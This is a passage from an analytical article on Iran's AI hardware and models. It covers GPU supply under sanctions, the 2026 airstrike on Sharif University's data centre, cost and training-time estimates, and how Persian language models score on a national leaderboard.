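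Afshin planned three months of testing and promised specialists and companies limited access within six. A public trial version was to follow in September 2025 and the final release in March 2026. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and it is unclear whether the final version came out. Sharif's president, Massoud Tajrishi, said in April that the university had been providing services to hundreds of companies, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. If he meant AI services, use had grown greatly since spring 2025, but he may have been counting everything the university's computing centre did.

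### Money, responsibility and electricity

Responsibility for the state's largest computing projects appears to have shifted from the ICT ministry to the vice-presidency for science. The ICT ministry paid half the cost of Simorgh, and its affiliated ICT Research Institute handled Maryam. The vice-presidency bought the GPUs for the farms and leads the AI platform. The science ministry, which is separate from the vice-presidency despite the similar name, oversees most public universities, including those where the machines are located.

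Recorded Future judged that the government-driven approach and economic isolation almost certainly hold back Iranian AI. The approach has some merit under an embargo, because few private buyers could afford a large stock of GPUs at grey-market prices. But it also gives officials an incentive to announce openings early, and the farms' shifting opening dates are consistent with this.

The National reported that $115 million was earmarked for AI, enough to buy about 25 Simorghs at the 2021 price. This is well under one percent of the $20 billion talked about earlier. It is not known how much of the $115 million went on hardware, and earmarked money in Iran may arrive late or not at all. Inflation also reduces what a budget fixed in rials can buy from sellers who want dollars.

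Electricity is also a difficulty, although the farms would need little by national standards. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such GPUs would use around 1.25 megawatts, or perhaps 2 with cooling. Reliability matters more than the amount, because a training run can take weeks and a power cut destroys any progress held only in the GPUs' memory. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals to limit the damage, but they still lose the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. A two-hour cut every day would remove at least 8 percent of a machine's working time, unless the operator ran generators.

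Iran had an energy crisis before the war, as Al Jazeera noted. Iran International has since reported that the country faces the winter after losing a third of its gas capacity, and gas plants generate most of Iran's electricity. It is not publicly known how often power cuts have stopped the GPU centres.

### The strike of 6 April 2026

Early on 6 April 2026, an airstrike hit Sharif's Information and Communication Technology Center. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) cited state media reports of damage to a mosque, laboratories and the data centre that supported the AI platform. Nobody was reported hurt, because the university had moved its classes online. Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor at Sharif, told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s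 Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

Tajrishi's descriptions of the damage became more severe. On the day of the strike he spoke of damage to a building. A day later he said that the enemy had "destroyed the entire infrastructure" because it did not want Iran to achieve AI technology. He then wrote in an open letter to other university presidents, published by Sharif University of Technology (2026), that critical digital infrastructure, servers and decades of research data had been lost. Accounts naturally change as people search the rubble, but the letter was also an appeal for condemnation of the attack. A student who worked at the centre told Hearst that the strike destroyed most of the equipment, a slightly milder account.

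The loss of servers and data is therefore fairly well established, although the evidence is the university's own account and the visible wreckage. The loss of GPUs is only presumed, since Tajrishi's letter does not mention them and the university has published no inventory from before or after the strike. If the platform's GPUs were in the building, the strike probably destroyed many of them. Some may have been in Sharif's separate Rapid Processing Center, whose director, Hossein Asadi, represented the university in the platform project. The war was in its sixth week by then and other campuses had already been attacked, so staff had time to move valuable cards elsewhere, but it is not known whether they did.

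The Fars news agency, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guards, accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a dissident former Sharif professor, of leaking the centre's coordinates. He pointed out that the centre was marked on Google Maps. Running the platform inside Iran protected it from sanctions and internet cuts, but concentrating it on one campus left it vulnerable to bombing. A backup of the software and data in another city would have reduced the loss, but there is no public indication that one existed.

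#### The dispute over military links

Neither the United States nor Israel has taken credit for the strike on Sharif or given an official reason for it, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Israel has claimed in general terms that Iran's armed forces use academic institutions, and it acknowledged attacking a different university over alleged weapons research. Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports that defence-related AI computing was the target but doesn't identify them, so they are weak evidence.

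There is some evidence of military work on the campus. Amirkabir's student newsletter said parts of the area hit were used for drone research. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, says the destroyed buildings included the Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drone development. He cautions that independent verification of military uses remains limited.

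Vesal called Sharif purely academic, and the student who worked at the computing centre denied it had any military connection. Both might be right about the parts of the university they knew. A drone laboratory in one building would not make the data centre next to it a military site, although the laboratory could have used the data centre's servers. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist at the digital rights group Miaan, thought Sharif probably had a dual role, but argued that almost every institution does under Iran's system. Without a statement from whoever ordered the strike, it isn't possible to say whether the target was the AI hardware or something near it.

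Strikes also hit Isfahan University of Technology. The second, on 29 March, damaged several buildings and wounded four staff, according to a Fars report relayed by Hearst. Ramezani writes that a source quoted by the Amirkabir newsletter described the facility hit there as long off limits to ordinary students. That doesn't sound like a computing centre that sells time to the public, so the 16 V100s may well have survived, but there is no confirmation.

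#### Putting a price on the damage

In June, Tajrishi put Sharif's losses at about $48.8 million, according to *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*, a report by Azattyk, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service. That figure covers the whole university, including buildings. At the triple price of $105,000 per H200, the full amount would buy about 465 cards. The university must have lost far fewer if it valued its cards at anything like that price, though the same money would cover more cards of an older model.

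The science ministry estimated that 44 scientific centres suffered more than 33 trillion tomans in material damage (a toman is ten rials), according to Lorestan University. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) converted this to $1.9 billion, which appears to be ten times too high. IRNA's *US-Israeli attacks caused over $40 million in damage to Shahid Beheshti University* (2026) equates 7.5 trillion tomans with $42.75 million, and at that rate 33 trillion is about $188 million. The lower total also fits the individual claims better, since Sharif and Shahid Beheshti would together account for about half of it.

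### Recovery and Afshin's claims in June 2026

On 15 June, ten weeks after the strike, Afshin told a press conference that Iran ranked among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). He acknowledged that a lack of computing had long been one of the main obstacles to turning research into products, but said that a major recent government investment "to expand the country's processing capacity" had helped to address it. He added that better computing had allowed dozens of technology firms to expand their work in AI.

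He did not give the number of GPUs, their speed or their location, and the report of his remarks does not mention the losses at Sharif. He may have been describing purchases made before the war, some of which the strike could have destroyed. Most of the new GPUs may instead have been at other sites and survived, in which case his claim would be accurate. The ranking does not show which explanation is right, because it concerns research output, and much AI research needs few or no GPUs. Asadi had been more pessimistic in March 2025, when he said that Iran compared poorly with its neighbours on AI indicators and cited a decline in research articles.

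Sharif has since resumed at least some AI work. In late November 2026 it launched a centre to apply AI to industrial energy use, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Such a centre can do useful work with a few GPUs or rented time at Amirkabir, so its opening is weak evidence that Sharif has replaced its data centre. The university has not announced how much of the AI platform is running again, or on what hardware.

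## What models Iran can train with this hardware

At the 30 petaflops that the ICT ministry promised, Simorgh could adapt an existing language model to Persian in an afternoon, but training a large model from scratch would take about 22 years. Both times come from a formula that works for any computer whose speed is roughly known.

### How long training takes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) gives the standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train one:

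C = 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one to multiply the parameter by another number and one to add the result to a running total. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

The training time is C divided by the computer's real speed, which is only a share of its theoretical peak. Engineers call this share utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, Simorgh would run at 9 petaflops. This assumption is slightly generous, because the GPU hours listed in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) work out to between 21 and 28 percent utilisation on H100s.

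Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023 on 2 trillion tokens of text. Pre-training a model with 7 billion parameters (training it from scratch) on that much text takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion operations, or 8.4 × 10^22. At 9 × 10^15 operations a second, Simorgh would need 9.3 million seconds, or 108 days. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on much less text, takes far less computation.

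| Job | Simorgh (30 petaflops) | One server with eight H200s (7.9 petaflops) | Isfahan's 16 V100s (2 petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 1.5 hours | 5.6 hours | 22 hours |
| Pre-train 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens | 108 days | 410 days | 4.4 years |
| Pre-train 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 22 years | 84 years | 333 years |

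The Simorgh column uses the promised speed, and the hardware running on launch day would have taken about twice as long.

The formula counts only arithmetic, so real jobs take longer, and some will not run at all, partly because they need too much memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs store each parameter along with its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, more than any single A100 has. Eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes, and a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 1,120 of those before the GPUs had loaded any text.

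Splitting a model across GPUs solves the memory problem but makes training speed depend on the links between them. The estimate of 4.4 years is therefore optimistic for Isfahan if its slow network has to connect V100s in several servers. Power cuts and broken cards add further delays.

The main constraint is probably that teams must share Simorgh with other users. Its operators rent it out in small pieces, and a team with a tenth of the machine would need about three years for the training run that takes 108 days on all of it.

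### What Iranian teams have trained

Most published work by Iranian teams is close to the top row of the table, and was often done on much weaker hardware. The teams usually start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it on Persian text. Many use low-rank adaptation, which saves a lot of memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of additional ones.

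A group at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran taught Persian to Phi-3 Mini, a small English model from Microsoft, using two RTX 3090s (Akhlaghi, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, *Persian-Phi*, 2025). These are gaming cards from 2020, which the group borrowed from the Iranian company Part AI. The group added about 5,000 Persian tokens to the model's vocabulary, because the original vocabulary split Persian almost letter by letter. They then trained the model on children's stories in both languages, followed by ordinary web text. The main training run took 12 days. By the formula, the whole of Simorgh could have done it in under four hours. The group also wanted to train a second version without the children's stories, to measure how much they helped, but did not have the GPUs for long enough.

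*PersianMind*, a Persian version of Llama 2 released in 2024, was also trained on gaming cards. Its model card lists their location as Tehran, but it is unclear where the other teams' GPUs are.

In *PersianLLaMA*, Abbasi, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023) pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and adapted a 13-billion-parameter one. They named scarce hardware and scarce Persian text as the two obstacles. The model trained from scratch had only about 1.3 tokens of text per parameter, whereas Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had nearly 300. Even one pass through that text in 12 days would have required about 60 percent hardware utilisation, so the team may not have used all the text.

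The best-known Iranian models are probably Part AI's Dorna and its successor Dorna2. The company has not published how much text or what hardware it used to train them.

One of the newest models is a medical one from a team led by the University of Isfahan. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model from the Canadian company Cohere on so little text that a single A100 could do the computation in about eight hours. The fine-tuned model scored 38.7 percent on the September 2023 Iranian basic medical sciences exam, above the pass mark of 36. But it was less consistent than the original model. When asked the same 168 questions five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 10, compared with 44 for the original.

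| Model | Source | Starting point | Parameters (billions) | New text (billions of tokens) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersianLLaMA 7B | Abbasi and colleagues | None (from scratch) | 7 | About 9 | Two A100s |
| PersianLLaMA 13B | Abbasi and colleagues | Llama 2 | 13 | About 0.2 | One A100 for 70 hours |
| PersianMind | *PersianMind* | Llama 2 | 7 | Nearly 2 | Four RTX 3090s |
| Dorna | Part AI | Llama 3 | 8 | Not published | Not published |
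| Dorna2 | Part AI | Llama 3.1 | 8 | Not published | Not published |
| Persian-Phi | Akhlaghi and colleagues | Phi-3 Mini | 3.9 | 4.7 | Two RTX 3090s |
| Gaokerena-V | Ghassabi and colleagues | Aya Expanse | 8 | 0.057 | Unclear |

Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and memory may explain this. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes and needs a data-centre GPU.

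One well-equipped person can train a small Persian model from scratch. The developer Sina Meraji released ibnsina-llm's *ibnsina-3b* in September 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens with eight H100s, which would take roughly nine days by the formula. Eight H200s would be just as fast. There is no evidence that it was trained in Iran, and one entry in its changelog is in Japanese time. The model is weak, scoring 32 percent on a Persian multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25, and according to its card, users should ask a larger model for facts.

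The formula is also useful for checking claims. Neuracoder's *Neura-FA-EN* is supposedly a 1.9-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 350 billion tokens in 18 days on eight A100s. That would take slightly more arithmetic than the cards could do in 18 days at their full theoretical speed, so at least one of the figures is almost certainly wrong.

Amirkabir and Sharif, the two universities most closely tied to the state's hardware, are more visible for testing models than for releasing them. Sharif's machine learning laboratory helped with MCILAB's *Open Persian LLM Alignment Leaderboard*. The state wants a large model of its own. Recorded Future reports that in December 2024 Vice-President Afshin reviewed a project at Tarbiat Modares University to design a "large native Iranian language model". According to CISTC, he announced plans for a large open-source Persian model in March 2025. No such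 model is publicly known to have been released.

### The Persian leaderboard

Amirkabir University's main contribution is the *Open Persian LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking that its LLM Lab runs with Part AI Research Center. The leaderboard began in 2024 with five tests, most of them multiple-choice. *MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version with 19 sets of questions and results for 41 models.

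Thirteen of the sets are original and cover subjects such as Persian verbs, proverbs, literature, Iranian law and religious rules. The largest of these has nearly 50,000 questions from Iranian olympiads and university and professional exams. The other six are English tests that the team translated and adapted to Iranian life. The team kept the test questions private because a model that has seen the answers during training gets an inflated score.

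These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | OpenAI | Not published | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 27 | 60.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Cohere | 8 | 51.1 |
| Hormoz-8B | Persian fine-tune | 8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 4 | 49.3 |
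| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 8 | 48.3 |
| Dorna2 | Part AI | 8 | 47.7 |
| Dorna | Part AI | 8 | 45.3 |
| PersianMind | Persian fine-tune | 7 | 35.1 |

Both Dorna models score lower than the Meta models they started from. This result is fairly credible because Part AI helped publish it despite having strong reason to want the opposite. Dorna2 also scored below Llama 3.1 overall in the older five-test version. Hormoz did best among the Persian fine-tunes, but its scores are so close to Aya Expanse's in every category that it may be a light adaptation of that model.

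Dorna had done better in the company's own tests, where human judges preferred its answers to Llama 3's in 37 percent of comparisons, preferred Llama 3's in 17 percent, and called the rest a tie. Both results could be right, because a model can learn to write Persian that people like while getting worse at exam questions. Farsi and colleagues suggest that Dorna fell behind because Part AI did not train it on reasoning or mathematics. Their tests did not cover long answers or conversation, where fine-tuning might help most.

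These scores cover models released up to mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

### Hardware and the other obstacles

Alireza Karami, the industrial AI expert, told The National that Iranian models are "impressive but small in scale" and need far more computing power to compete with foreign ones. The leaderboard results partly support his view. Within each model family, larger models generally score higher, and those with around 30 billion parameters beat those with 8 billion by about ten points. Iranian teams using gaming cards cannot easily adapt the larger models.

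Dorna scored below Llama, the model it started from, but the choice of training text is a more likely cause than a shortage of GPUs. Meta had already done the part of the training that needs the most computing power, and Part AI could have matched Llama's score by leaving the model unchanged.

Teams with far better hardware have also decided against training from scratch. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) trained a Hebrew model on 80 H200s rented from a cloud service, which an Iranian team could not do, but still started from existing models because of the cost. Qatar's *Fanar 2.0* (2026) started from Google's Gemma 3 27B. It estimates that pre-training a competitive model of that size would take 10^23 to 10^24 operations, far beyond the project's budget. Fine-tuning foreign models is therefore not in itself a sign of scarcity. Qatar's extra GPUs did allow it to adapt a model more than three times the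 size of Dorna.

A shortage of Persian text may limit Iran's models before computing power does. *Matina* (Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens and says that a lack of varied, good-quality text had slowed the development of Persian models. By the formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through that corpus would take about four days on Simorgh, or 15 days on one H200 server. The earlier example used 2 trillion tokens, 27 times as many, so most of them would have to be in other languages. Less filtered collections of Persian web pages are bigger but contain a lot of junk. Akhlaghi and colleagues started with 75 million documents and kept 6.1 million after removing duplicates, advertising and surplus news reports.

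Specialised Persian text is even scarcer. Ghassabi and colleagues collected 90 million tokens of Persian medical writing, compared with 1.1 billion in a similar English collection. They also discarded more than 80 percent of the doctors' answers they gathered from online forums, largely because Iranian doctors' replies are so short. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) argues that the shortage of human-labelled examples is also a bottleneck, but acknowledges that test results cannot separate its effect from those of model size or the amount of training text.

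Many of the people who could do this work leave. A 2021 survey by the Iran Migration Observatory, cited by Recorded Future, found that 50 percent of people in start-ups and 44 percent of graduates planned to emigrate. Their reasons included censorship, unpredictable internet rules and low pay. AI coding agents may reduce the number of specialists a project needs. Meraji had them run the training and testing of IbnSina under his direction. But he used Claude Code, from the American company Anthropic, and the embargo probably prevents a developer in Iran from buying such a service lawfully.

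Iranian AI companies are also short of money. Recorded Future cites a forecast that Iranian start-ups in all sectors would raise about $28 million in 2025, which would buy fewer than 270 H200s at grey-market prices. Of 85 Iranian AI companies in one database, 60 had no outside funding and 17 had closed.

The state fills part of the gap, but slowly. A council that answers to the supreme leader reviewed 18,000 documents before approving a national AI organisation, which opened in July 2024. By March 2025, the Tasnim news agency had reported that the government might dissolve it. Recorded Future also thinks officials draw scarce researchers away from more advanced work, for example by having 70 professors design AI assistants for ministers.

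These obstacles are hard to separate from the hardware shortage because sanctions contribute to several of them. Sanctions deter investors as well as chip sellers, and researchers who can't get GPUs have another reason to emigrate. Still, the shortage seems decisive only for large models. Iran has enough GPUs in total for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but researchers struggle to get time on them. The Shahid Beheshti group, for example, had to borrow two gaming cards even though it worked in the same city as Simorgh.

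### Using models instead of training them

It may not matter to a hospital or bank in Tehran who trained a model, as long as it works in Persian. Gemma 3 27B fits on one 80-gigabyte A100. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card, with some loss of quality. Gemma 3 27B scored about 12 points higher than Dorna2, and users don't have to train anything. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Learning* (2025), which has a co-author at Sharif, also ranked an earlier Google model, Gemma 2, first.

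On this view, Iran should use its GPUs to run models and do modest fine-tuning for local needs. *Matina*, for example, describes separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained for cooking, tourism, culture, translation and summarisation, with a program that sends each request to the right one. *Extending LLMs to New Languages* supports the general approach, finding that the strength of the original model is critical when Persian text is limited. A developer who waits a year can start from a better model free of charge.

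A single card serves only a few people at a time, so a service for millions of Iranians would need a lot of hardware even without training. Foreign models also do poorly on questions about Iran. GPT-4.1 was the only model to score above 50 percent on the leaderboard's questions about Iranian law and religious rules, with 52.8, and Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5. Fine-tuning has not fixed this so far, since Dorna2 scored 31.7, half a point above Llama 3.1. Iranian developers also depend on American and Chinese companies to keep releasing models, though nobody can withdraw the copies already in Iran.

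That dependence probably matters more to the government than to most users, because officials want a model that does not rely on foreign suppliers. Even much richer countries have not built one. Middle East AI News' *Qatar's national AI platform's powerful upgrade explained* describes Fanar 2.0 as having no dependency on outside AI providers, although it started from a Google model and runs on Nvidia chips.

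### The size of the gap

Qatar's team built Fanar 2.0 on 256 H100s, according to Middle East AI News. The chips have a combined half-precision peak of about 253 petaflops, more than eight times Simorgh's promised speed, and could finish the 108-day job in 13 days. Fanar is a university research project, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are investing on a much larger scale.

Meta used about 2,000 A100s to train Llama 2 in 2023, according to Abbasi and colleagues. That is about 20 times the estimated number of GPUs in Simorgh, and the largest AI companies now have far more.

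There is some public evidence for about 125 GPUs in Iran: roughly 100 A100s inferred for Simorgh, 16 V100s in Isfahan and eight H200s at Amirkabir, assuming it has a single server of them. Together they would provide about 40 petaflops at half precision, less than a sixth of what Qatar used for Fanar. Iran must have more, because Part AI has GPUs to lend and the vice-presidency for science bought an unknown number for its GPU farms. A few hundred data-centre GPUs is a reasonable guess for the whole country, but military or private stocks could make the real number much higher.
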